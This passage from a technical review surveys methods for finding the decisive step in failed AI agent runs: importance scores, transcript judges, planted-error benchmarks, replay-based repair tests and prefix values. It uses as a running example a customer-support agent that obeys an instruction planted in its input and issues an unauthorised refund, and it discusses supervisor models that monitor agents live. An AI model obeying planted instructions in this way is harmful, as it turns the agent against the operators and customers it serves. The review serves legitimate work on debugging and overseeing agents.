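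Their score finds good runs in a mixed collection. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they ranked runs from throughout an agent's training. The top five by their score earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The top five by the Q gap alone earned 117, and all reached the 1,000-step limit. Part of this advantage is built in, since the multiplier is an estimate of future reward.

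### Scores based on what the agent might really do

All the scores in the table except entropy give weight to actions the agent would never take. Recent work on language-model agents mostly samples actions from the agent's own policy instead, which can reverse the ranking of states.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. In each of 294 states from 70 tasks, they drew several actions from the agent's policy, let the agent finish each run using its most probable choices, and calculated the standard deviation of the final rewards. In more than half of the states, the choice of action had almost no effect on the reward. In about 10%, the standard deviation was above 0.4 (the maximum is 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1).

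Entropy was higher in the critical states, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues assumed. Both the result and the assumption can be right for the agents studied. A robot trained with a bonus for randomness has low entropy only where the choice matters, while a search agent trained without that bonus has high entropy when several queries look plausible and it can't predict which will work. An auditor who uses entropy therefore has to know how the agent was trained, or they could rank the least critical states highest.

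A dangerous state in which the agent always makes the right choice is also critical by the Q gap but not by the standard deviation over the agent's own actions. At the courier's crossing, for example, the robot always waits, so the standard deviation is exactly 0. At the fork, it is 0.04 when the Q values are weighted by how often the robot takes each route. The standard deviation therefore points to the fork, but it would do so after a successful delivery too, so it doesn't help explain the failure.

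*Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the variance idea to language models that use tools, and shows why mixed outcomes at a step can mislead. In one task, a tool the agent needs is missing at first, and the agent should wait until it becomes available. In one batch of attempts, a Gemma model correctly waited every time, but the rewards still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. A search for steps with mixed outcomes would have flagged this step, even though the model acted the same way there in every attempt.

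To separate the two sources of variation, they freeze the conversation before the step, draw several alternative actions, and run the rest of the task several times after each. Differences between the actions' average results show how much the action matters, and differences among runs with the same action show the effect of later chance. They also require *headroom*, meaning that some action must do better than the reference policy's average. If the reference is the courier's own policy, the crossing has no headroom because the robot already waits every time. The fork has headroom of 0.025 because the robot sometimes takes the tunnel.

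### How researchers tested the scores

There is no answer key that lists the truly important decisions in a video game, so researchers test the rankings indirectly. Pouget and colleagues build *pruned policies*, which keep the agent's choices in the top-ranked states and use the default action everywhere else. If the ranking is good, a small share of the states should be enough to recover most of the original reward. This is how much they had to restore to recover 90% of it, compared with restoring states in random order:

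| Task | States restored: ranked | States restored: random order | Steps using the agent's policy: ranked | Steps using the agent's policy: random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid (walking to a goal) | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Seaquest | 48% | 94% | 92% | 91% |

The CartPole result is impressive on both measures. The Breakout figure of 10% is less impressive than it looks, because the agent visits those states so often that it still made its own choices in 54% of steps. In Seaquest, the ranking saved no steps compared with a random order. In six of the 23 Atari games tested, no pruned policy reached 90%, which the paper attributes to having too many distinct states to rank.

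Masking tests do the reverse by disrupting the steps that a method ranks highest. Cheng and colleagues take the stretch of a run with the highest average importance, replace the actions there with random ones and measure the average change in reward, d. The *fidelity score* is

log(d / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the run. If a stretch covering 10% of the run accounts for half of the possible change, the score is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.6 with natural logarithms. A score of zero means that the damage is only in proportion to the length. Over 500 trajectories per method, their simplified mask had about the same fidelity as StateMask and took 16.8% less time to train.

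These tests are somewhat circular. The mask is trained to find the steps where random actions change the average reward, and the test then randomizes the actions at those steps. A high score shows that the training worked and that average reward is sensitive to those steps, but not that any of them caused a particular crash.

Using the ranking to guide further training tests it more independently. Cheng and colleagues continued training agents from states that the mask selected, mixed with ordinary starting points. This raised a simulated driving agent's reward from 10.3 to 17.0, compared with 11.7 when they selected the states at random. The selection method made little difference for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, whose reward rose from 3,559 to 3,664 with the mask and to 3,649 without it.

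Chen and colleagues ran a particularly clean version of this test. They calculated the variance due to the action at two points in each of two kinds of task, then trained the Gemma model at each point separately.

| Task and point trained | Variance due to the action | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool: after the tool arrives | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Missing tool: before it arrives | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
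| Missing information: before the user supplies it | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Missing information: after the user supplies it | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

In both tasks, training helped more at the point with the higher variance, though the gain in the second task is small and they call it directional. The best point to train also depends on the model. Training the response before the missing tool arrived raised the accuracy of Nemotron, another language model, by 4.4 points, but it made Gemma worse.

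Amir and Amir ran a user study to test whether the scores help people. They showed participants summaries of several Pac-Man agents and asked them to pick one to play on their behalf. Participants were significantly more likely to pick the better agent after seeing the clips with the widest Q gaps than after seeing random clips or the opening moments of play.

Huang and colleagues gave 60 people a harder comparison between two simulated drivers, one that crashed about once every 700 time steps and one that crashed about once every 640. Participants who had seen how both drivers behaved in their critical states chose to take control from the worse one significantly more often (p = 0.001). Those who had watched a minute of ordinary driving or a set of random states showed no significant difference. The first group also reported more trust in the better driver, but that difference was not statistically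 significant.

In an earlier study of Pong with 72 people, participants strongly distrusted an agent after seeing it make a wrong move in a critical state. But almost half of those who had seen only correct moves still wanted to take control in similar situations. So seeing critical states can help people compare agents without making them good at deciding when to intervene.

Pouget and colleagues compared a good CartPole policy with a poor one and found that the two agreed on 80% of the actions in the 10% of states ranked most important. They differed mostly in lower-ranked states. Their explanation is that training gets the most important decisions right first. If that holds for other agents, a trained agent's remaining mistakes will often be in states near the bottom of an importance ranking, and anyone using the ranking to look for mistakes could miss them.

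### Where to look and what to guard

The best argument for these scores is that they take little computation and don't require a failed run to study. If an agent has learned Q values, the gap takes one subtraction per state. An auditor doesn't have to restore snapshots or match random numbers, and can rank the states before the agent goes into service. The saving is smaller for language-model agents, which usually don't come with Q values. Shen and colleagues turned to entropy because estimating criticality by repeated sampling took too much computation to do routinely.

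An auditor with a week to review an agent has much the same problem as Torrey and Taylor's teacher, who can give advice only a limited number of times. It makes sense to spend the week on states where a mistake would have serious consequences, without assuming that the agent makes mistakes there. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in training, where a state may be critical even though the agent has already settled on the best action.

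For the courier, the crossing is the right place for a safeguard, such as a wheel lock that releases only when the traffic clears. The lock would have no effect today because the robot always waits. But if a faulty software update made the robot choose at random at the crossing, its delivery rate would fall from 87.5% to 48%, whereas the same fault at the fork would reduce it only to 85%. An engineer who wants more deliveries from the current robot should work on the fork, where always taking the bridge would raise the rate to 90%.

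An investigator can also use the scores to decide which steps to rerun first when each rerun takes a lot of time or compute. Reruns that start from points in the failed run can show where its chance of success dropped, information the scores don't provide.

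## Asking a reader to find the decisive step

The most common way to investigate a failed run of a language-model agent is to read its transcript. A person, or another language model acting as a judge, names the *decisive step*, the one that determined the outcome. This requires only the transcript, so an investigator can do it after the agent and its environment are no longer available.

### What the reader has to find

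In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) turned this practice into a test for language models. Their dataset, Who&When, contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and a model scores by naming the same agent and step.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write out the definition behind these labels. Keep everything before step t as it was, replace the action at t with a feasible better one, and run the rest again. If the new run succeeds, step t is a decisive error. A run can contain several, and the label goes to the earliest:

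t* = the smallest t for which correcting the action at step t turns the failure into a success.

The definition is counterfactual, but a reader has to imagine the corrected run rather than carry it out. In the courier's failed run, the choice at the fork is the decisive step only if the tunnel was open, and the record doesn't show whether it was.

Choosing the "earliest" step can also single out one that wasn't a mistake. The customer-support agent that obeyed a planted instruction could have passed the customer to a person before it looked up the order, and no money would have moved. Under the definition, its first step was therefore a decisive error, although there is nothing wrong with looking up an order. Annotators presumably ignore such cases, so they rely on an idea of a mistake that the definition doesn't contain.

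In 2025, the best methods Zhang and colleagues tried named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than picking at random.

### Consequences that look worse than the cause

In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the misses to *downstream contamination*. An agent passes a plausible but wrong argument to a tool, gets a string of errors and retries several times. The retries look far worse than the original call, so a method that rates each step separately picks a retry as the decisive step. In a Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the later steps trying to recover.

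Their method, SOAP, corrects for this without asking a judge. It feeds failed transcripts to an open-weight model and records the model's activations at each step. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so the common patterns in these activations mostly reflect ordinary behavior. A step gets a high error score S if it matches a chosen band of those patterns poorly.

SOAP then uses the model's attention weights to estimate how heavily each later step draws on each earlier one. For step i, it averages the error scores of the later steps, weighted by how much they draw on i. If B(i) is that average, the final score is

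S(i) + γB(i), with γ between 0 and 1.

The wrong click may look ordinary on its own, but its score rises because the odd steps after it depend on it. SOAP doesn't need step labels to build its patterns, though it uses some labelled runs to choose γ and other settings.

These are some of the step accuracies that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues measured on the two parts of Who&When:

| Method | Model | Algorithm-generated systems | Hand-crafted systems |
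|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole log at once | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Judge reads step by step | GPT-4o | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| ErrorProbe (one prompt analyzes, another verifies) | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The improvement since 2025 is real, but the test sets are small. Only half of the 58 hand-crafted runs were in the test set, so a score of 34.5% means about 10 correct answers. The models in the table are also well behind the best current models.

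ReCast also uses activations, but it trains on labelled steps. Jin and colleagues found that decisive steps closely resemble the steps around them in a model's activations, so they trained a network on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs to distinguish the two, partly by measuring how far each step departs from the average step of a successful run. ReCast beat the strongest earlier method by 5.65 percentage points on the algorithm-generated runs and 9.19 on the hand-crafted ones.

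Neither method changes anything in the run. Attention shows that a later step used an earlier one, but not that changing the earlier step would have made the task succeed. And a network trained to reproduce labels can't identify causes more reliably than the labels do.

### How good the labels are

Many failed runs contain more than one mistake. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a Who&When run in which the labelled step was reasonable but uninformative exploration. The agents later got stuck, and the run ended when a content filter rejected a request and the program stopped. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found that judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases, and that most of the labels didn't mark a drop in the agent's measured chance of success.

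*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* attributes much of the judges' poor record to the benchmarks, since a benchmark with one right answer marks other defensible answers wrong. That would explain some of the low scores, but it doesn't help an investigator choose between the defensible answers.

The cause of a failure may not be a decision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the earliest event that led to each of 95 failures, most of them from Who&When, and classifies only 40 of those events as decisions. Transcript judges are bad at noticing this. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), people traced 56 of 102 failures to the software that carries out a model's tool calls, but a judge that read each log in one go blamed the model for 97. More complete logs help. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) says the TraceElephant benchmark reported gains of up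 to 76.5% when judges also saw the agents' inputs and the execution context.

### Planting the error

When people can't agree on the decisive step in a natural failure, one solution is to create failures in which that step is known. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger 2026 successor to Who&When, does this for 12,326 runs drawn from 26 benchmarks. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, adds an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes the agent commit an error there, and then lets the agent continue. If the run fails, the pipeline labels the step with the planted error as decisive.

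This is much better evidence than an annotator's opinion, because the same opening steps had led to success. It doesn't quite prove what caused the failure in each run, because a restarted agent can fail by chance even without a planted error. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the runs also have more than one acceptable answer.

Planted errors have a different weakness, which is that a program can often find them from wording alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested a deliberately limited program that scores the words of each step separately and picks the highest-scoring step, so it can't compare a claim with anything earlier in the run. It found the planted error in all 311 text-game runs from Who&When Pro and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another agent system. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found it in 58.8% of the text-game runs.

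The planted error is even easier to find in the text games, because the agent's steps no longer include written reasoning once it resumes after the error. Choosing the last step that has any reasoning, without reading it, is correct in 310 of the 311 runs.

Xu and Gao then tested whether judges use this cue. They filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text and left the error where it was. Judges without special training lost at most 9 points, so they hadn't been relying on the cue much. Small models fine-tuned on the labels, which had scored between 99.7% and 100%, lost between 31 and 99 points. A company that trained a debugging model on such data and trusted its test score could get a tool that fails on ordinary logs.

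A third dataset, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with natural failures, and the two kinds give opposite results:

| Method | Planted errors (108) | Natural failures (55) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word scores, one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1, reading the run so far | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The tie in the last column depends entirely on the mixture. Some of the difference may come from the kind of task, since all the coding failures were planted, but the middle column is still the most relevant to investigating a real incident.

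### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always picks the last step, whatever the trajectory contains. On three sets of failures by agents serving simulated airline and retail customers, the rule matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than any other method they tested.

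The agents in these sets usually failed by giving up while the task was still possible, either by stopping or by handing the customer to a person. No earlier action had made the task impossible, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures to look for a change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. They found such a change in only 66 of the failures (11.1%). Where replay could confirm a decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

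The convention also made judges look worse than they were. A Mistral model had mostly been using a different definition of the decisive step. When Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counts as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

Always guessing the same position works much less well on Who&When. The best such guess is the first step for the algorithm-generated runs, which is right 16% of the time, and the last step for the hand-crafted runs, which is right 12% of the time. That 12% still beats the 8.8% that the original study reported for the hand-crafted runs. Naagarajan and Streif suggest reporting a method's gain over the best fixed guess, and several later systems show a clear gain.

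### Acting on the diagnosis

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, dispense with labels and score a diagnosis by what happens when someone acts on it. A judge reads a failed run and returns a step number and one replacement action. The test then goes as follows:

1. Restore the environment to its state just before that step by re-executing the earlier actions, and check that every observation matches the recording exactly.
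2. Execute the replacement action and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent continue alone to the end. Do this five times.
4. Repeat the procedure from the same step with the agent's original action, again five times. This is the *placebo*.

The score, *causal repair*, is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo. The judge can't send the agent any advice, because the software discards or shortens free text in the replacement action.

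The placebo controls for successes that a restart alone would produce. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

The runs come from a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents pay refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. The environment has no randomness of its own, so any variation comes from the agent. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat and that it escaped in at most one in five restarts from its first irreversible action. That left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

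One of them shows how the scoring works. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models diagnosed the run:

| Models | Step | Replacement | Success after replacement | Success after placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, including Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
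| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Change a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The agent succeeded in three of five continuations from step 42 with its own refund, so Gemini's correction did harm. That success rate also suggests the faulty email was partly bad luck, though five continuations are too few to be sure.

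Over all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order means little. The Claude models also ran below maximum reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Haiku rose to +47.4, which would have put it fourth.

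Always naming the last step doesn't work here. When Canale and Soulis required GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step of every run but let it choose the replacement action, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. When models chose the last step without being required to, their corrections worked 90% of the time, because in most of those cases the agent had only left out a final action.

Agreement with other readers was a poor substitute for the replay. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of the runs, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth in causal repair.

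Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Where the final records contained three or more kinds of error, the average repair was only +13.4 points. One would expect this if several independent mistakes had contributed, since undoing one leaves the others in place. Such a run probably has no single decisive step.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also asked whether a model that can explain a failure could have stopped it. In this version, a supervisor model watches the run and sees each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before the agent executes it. The supervisor can replace one action in the whole run. It doesn't know whether the run will fail, and 25 successful runs are mixed in with the 62 failures.

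| Model | Repair after reading the failed run | Repair when supervising live |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

Only Sol's drop of 14.5 points was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Sol tended to step in early, and in 81% of its interventions on failing runs it made the agent read a document or an order rather than correcting the pending action. The agent could then still make the same mistake. When Sol was told that the run had failed, it placed its correction at the mistake.

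Hindsight helped one of the four models a lot, and the evidence for the others is inconclusive. The best live supervisors were Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, with no reliable difference between them. After subtracting 5 points per intervention, they averaged +29.1 and +27.5 over all 87 runs, while Sol averaged +18.1. An operator who chooses a supervisor by the quality of its incident reports could therefore end up with a worse live supervisor.

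### Where a repair works and where the failure began

ReplayRCA measures whether a correction works, which Canale and Soulis explicitly distinguish from finding the root cause. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either reading the policy at step 5 or paying the right amount at step 40 could save the run. Both corrections get full credit under ReplayRCA if they work equally well, but only step 5 would count under the Who&When definition.

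The results may also not generalize far beyond these failures. Canale and Soulis used one simulated environment, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. When they tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, only three were systematic, and the agent recovered from those in 60% to 80% of placebo replays. If better agents fail mostly by chance, fewer of their failures will have a step where one correction reliably makes the difference.

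Chance in the environment would complicate the score further. Suppose a judge proposes replacing the courier's choice of the bridge with the tunnel. If the replay keeps the bridge closed but redraws the tunnel's condition at random, the tunnel succeeds 80% of the time and the placebo never does, so the causal repair is +80 points. If the replay redraws the condition of both, the placebo succeeds 90% of the time and the same diagnosis scores −10.

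## Restarting the run from each step

An investigator with a working copy of the agent and its environment can restart the agent many times from each step of a failed run and measure where its chance of success fell, whereas a judge who reads a transcript has to guess.

### Prefix values and value drops

The *prefix value* V(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it restarts just after step t of its own run, with everything up to that point unchanged and everything after it rerun. V(0) is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task. After the last step, T, nothing is left to rerun, so V(T) is 0 for a failed run and 1 for a successful one.

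In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen and colleagues define four more terms:

- The *value drop* at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t). It is negative if the agent's chances improved.
- The *responsibility share* of a step is its drop divided by V(0).
- The *decisive step* is the one with the largest drop. (This differs from the definition behind the Who&When labels.)
- The *point of no return* is the first step after which the prefix value stays close to zero.

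When we add up the drops, every value from the middle of the run appears twice with opposite signs and cancels out:

[V(0) − V(1)] + [V(1) − V(2)] + … + [V(T − 1) − V(T)] = V(0) − V(T).

The drops therefore sum to the initial chance of success, V(0), minus the outcome. In a failed run the outcome is 0, so the drops sum to V(0) and the shares sum to 1. Several steps can share responsibility for a failure, and a step that improved the agent's chances gets a negative share.

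These are the values for the courier's failed run, if each restart draws the traffic, the bridge and the tunnel afresh unless the robot has already met them:

| Restart point | Chance of delivery | Drop at this step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | 0.875 | | |
| After waiting, at the fork | 0.875 | 0 | 0% |
| After taking the bridge and finding it closed | 0 | 0.875 | 100% |

Restarting before either decision gives 0.875, so waiting gets no share of the failure. This improves on the importance scores, which all rank the crossing first. But the second step gets all of the failure, even though the robot picked the better route there.

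### Separating the choice from the luck

In its second step, the courier robot chose the bridge, which raised its chance of delivery from 0.875 to 0.9, and then found the bridge closed, which cut the chance to 0. The prefix values record only the net change of −0.875.

The action value Q, which reflects the choice but not yet its result, separates the two:

V(t) − V(t − 1) = [Q − V(t − 1)] + [V(t) − Q].

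The first bracket is the advantage of the action, +0.025 for the bridge. The second is the effect of chance, −0.9 for the closure. In a deterministic environment an action has only one possible result, so Q equals V(t) and the second bracket is zero. The drop then equals the negative of the advantage, even if the agent chooses its actions at random.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat chance as the moves of an imaginary second player called nature. Their starting example is two people who each buy a ticket in a fair lottery. One wins, but neither chose better numbers, so the difference is entirely nature's doing. They prove that any outcome equals the average outcome plus the agent's advantages (skill) plus nature's (luck). For the courier's run:

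0.875 + 0 + 0.025 − 0.9 = 0.

The zero is for waiting, which was neither better nor worse than usual and involved no luck. The 2024 proof requires the agent to see the full state of the world. A language-model agent sees only its own history, but Pan and Schölkopf (2026) show in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the same decomposition still holds.

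They use the split to train agents, with a network that learns what might happen next. An investigator could estimate the split for one step by repeating the recorded action several times, letting the agent continue after each result, and averaging the outcomes to get Q. This works for a search query or a program with random output, but not for an event that nobody can sample again, such as a customer's reply.

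### Measuring prefix values on coding agents

Shen and colleagues measured prefix values for agents that fix bugs in real Python software, using 150 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The main agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and could take up to 100 steps. A fix counted as working if it passed the official tests.

To restore a failed run, they re-executed its recorded commands in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment. After every step, they compared the output and the changed files with the recording. They then gave the agent its original message history and let it continue with a new random seed and the rest of the 100 steps.

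A chance of success estimated from a few restarts is noisy, so they concentrated the restarts where the value seemed to change:

1. Restart eight times from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that.
2. Where neighboring estimates differ by 0.25 or more, restart from the steps in between to narrow down the drop.
3. Increase the number of restarts to 32 on each side of the largest drop.
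4. Look for the earliest point from which the agent's chance of success is below 15% with 95% confidence. No successes in 24 restarts is enough, but one success is not.

The fourth step shows that "no return" is an exaggeration, because a run past that point could still have a small chance of success. Each curve took an average of 331 restarts, including about 55 used only to test judges' labels.

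Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 tasks, out of 150, that the agent solved in two to six of its eight initial attempts. It solved 77 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. If an agent almost never solves a task, V(0) is already near zero and no step can lower it much. Restarting therefore reveals no drop when an agent always makes the same mistake, and the same is true of any comparison against the agent's usual behavior.

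About a quarter of the runs (24 of 94) couldn't be replayed, mostly because a command printed something different the second time, such as a random token. Excluding these runs left environments that behave almost deterministically, where the drop is close to minus the advantage. The courier's failed run usually couldn't be replayed either, because the bridge would be open nine times out of ten on a second attempt.

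This left 47 failed runs. A second agent, based on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, supplied another 60.

### Sudden and gradual failures

Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if the drop at a single step accounts for at least half of the total loss, and *erosion* if no step's drop does. Most failures were erosion, with 30 of 47 for the main agent and 40 of 60 for the second.

One of the cliffs occurred in a task involving a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. After step 5, the agent had confirmed the bug and was reading the right part of the code, and 9 of 32 restarts from that point succeeded. At step 6, it decided that the fault must be in a different class and ran a search for it. The search itself was harmless, but the agent had settled on a false explanation, and none of the 32 restarts from there succeeded.

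A failure on a bug in the algebra library SymPy was more gradual. The agent formed a wrong idea about the bug around step 7 and pursued it for another twenty steps. Its chance of success was still 20 in 32 when it formed the idea, and it reached the point of no return only at step 28.

The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. The point of no return followed a median of six steps later. The action at the decisive step was a read 81% of the time, but 75% of all steps were reads, so this barely distinguishes decisive steps from others.

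*PIVOT* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that plan trips. It keeps the first k steps of a failed plan, regenerates the rest, and looks for the largest k for which the new plan can still satisfy the constraint that the old one violated. The error became unavoidable partway through in 14 of 20 cases, at the first step in 4, and at the last step in 2. The plan violated the constraint only later, when the agent assembled its pieces.

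The position of the decisive step is much less certain than these examples suggest. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeats of their procedure on the measured curves, it picked the same step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. With 32 restarts on each side, an estimated drop of 0.3 is quite uncertain, and an erosion has several drops of similar size. They consider the point of no return more reliable because finding it requires only evidence that the value is low, not a comparison between drops.

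The step limit also affects the curves. A restart from step 80 has only 20 steps left, so a late drop could reflect a shortage of steps rather than a bad decision. Shen and colleagues gave each restart the full 100 steps in ten runs, and the largest drop moved later in four of them and earlier in none. For the second agent, which often hit the limit, the largest drop moved later in all ten.

### Judges' labels on the curves

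Four OpenAI models each read the main agent's 47 failed runs to find the first mistake. In their 188 answers, they named a step 162 times and found no mistake 26 times. The named step was the decisive step in only 7 answers. It came before the decisive step in 67, between the decisive step and the point of no return in 45, and after the point of no return in 43.

The figure of 7 in 188 is a harsh measure of the judges, because the procedure they were compared with often picks a different step when it is repeated. A fairer test is whether the agent's chance of success fell at all at the step a judge named. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent at least 16 times before and at least 16 times after every labelled step, and for 107 of the 162 labels (66%) they measured no drop.

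Part of this was unavoidable, because a run past the point of no return has almost no chance of success left to lose. But even if all 43 of those late labels are among the 107, 64 of the other 119 labels showed no measured drop. With 16 restarts on each side, a real drop of 0.1 could easily go undetected, so some of these steps probably did a little harm. Only 9 of the 162 labels showed a drop of 0.2 or more. The second agent's results were similar.

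A judge can also correctly identify a mistake but be wrong about its effect. In the SymPy run, two judges picked step 7, where the agent formed the wrong idea. The other two picked step 34, where it applied the wrong fix, six steps after the point of no return. Both steps are mistakes, so either label can help someone assess whether the agent reasoned badly, but neither shows where the agent lost the task.

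### Starting over at the measured point

If a run is going badly, an operator can stop it and start the task again with the steps that remain. Shen and colleagues define the *restart point* as the first step at which a fresh attempt is at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They used the curves to estimate what several rules for starting over would achieve:

| When the agent starts over | Success on the failed runs | Success on a random run |
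|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| At the decisive step | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| At the point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| At OpenAI o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always after step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The main result is that restarting at the measured restart point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at any judge's label lowered it. But on the failed runs alone (middle column), restarting at GPT-6.1 Sol's labels did slightly better than restarting at the measured point. Restarting every run after step 10 did better still, because the fresh attempt had most of its steps left.

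The measured rules come out ahead in the last column because Shen and colleagues, who had curves only for failed runs, assumed that these rules would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. They did count false alarms against the judges, and GPT-6.1 Sol had found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. The comparison is good evidence that false alarms substantially worsen results, but not that an operator could achieve 0.57. Measuring the values takes hundreds of restarts, so an operator would have to estimate them during the run.

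They also actually restarted the agent, eight times for each of the 30 failed runs that had a restart point. These attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% for restarting and an estimated 26% for continuing. In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, where restarting is the same as continuing, so any difference between the two estimates is noise. The benefit is easier to believe in runs where the agent had already done something. In one run with a restart point at step 10, the chance of success from continuing was about 0.34, and 6 of the 8 restarts succeeded.

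### Redrawing one step

Causal Agent Replay, the tool that Shah built, asks a slightly different question about each step. It keeps everything before step k, has the same model choose step k again, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times and reports how much less often the bad outcome occurs than in the original run, with a confidence interval. The redrawn choice may turn out the same as the original. (The tool can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model from step k onward.)

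Redrawing step k is the same as restarting just after step k − 1. In a failed run, the measured effect is therefore the prefix value V(k − 1), not the drop in value at step k. Harmless early steps look important because redrawing an early step also redraws every later decision, including the one that mattered.

Suppose the refund agent obeys the planted instruction in 60% of runs, and that once it has decided to refund, it always does. In the run under study it paid the refund. These would be the results:

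| Step redrawn | How often the refund is avoided | Drop at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | 0 |
| Decide to refund | 40% | 0.4 |
| Call the refund tool | 0% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 0% | 0 |

Looking up the order did no harm, but it appears to matter as much as the decision to refund. The same problem arises with the courier, where redrawing either the wait or the choice of route avoids the failure 87.5% of the time.

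Shah's solution is the *point-of-commitment rule*, which assigns responsibility to the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. This is the last step where choosing again could have prevented the failure. The rule correctly picks the decision to refund, and for the courier it picks the choice of the bridge. In a test on an artificial three-step model where the middle step determined the outcome, the rule picked that step.

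The rule works well when the chance of success falls suddenly but can mislead when it falls gradually. In the SymPy run, the largest drop came at step 6, but some restarts still succeeded long after that, so applying the rule would select a much later step, where the agent lost its last small chance. The result also depends on the number of restarts. A 5% chance of success is hard to distinguish from zero with 10 restarts but easy with 200, so running more restarts could shift the blame to a later step.

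Subtracting neighboring results avoids both problems. The effect of redrawing step k minus the effect of redrawing step k + 1 is V(k − 1) − V(k), the value drop in the last column of the table. The subtraction requires no extra restarts, though the difference between two noisy estimates is noisier than either one.

Shah notes that isolating a step's direct effect would require the same random draws in every branch, which is difficult once the branches contain different text. Redrawing one step at a time also can't divide responsibility between two steps that cause a failure only in combination, so the tool has a separate method for those cases.

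### Substituting a corrected step

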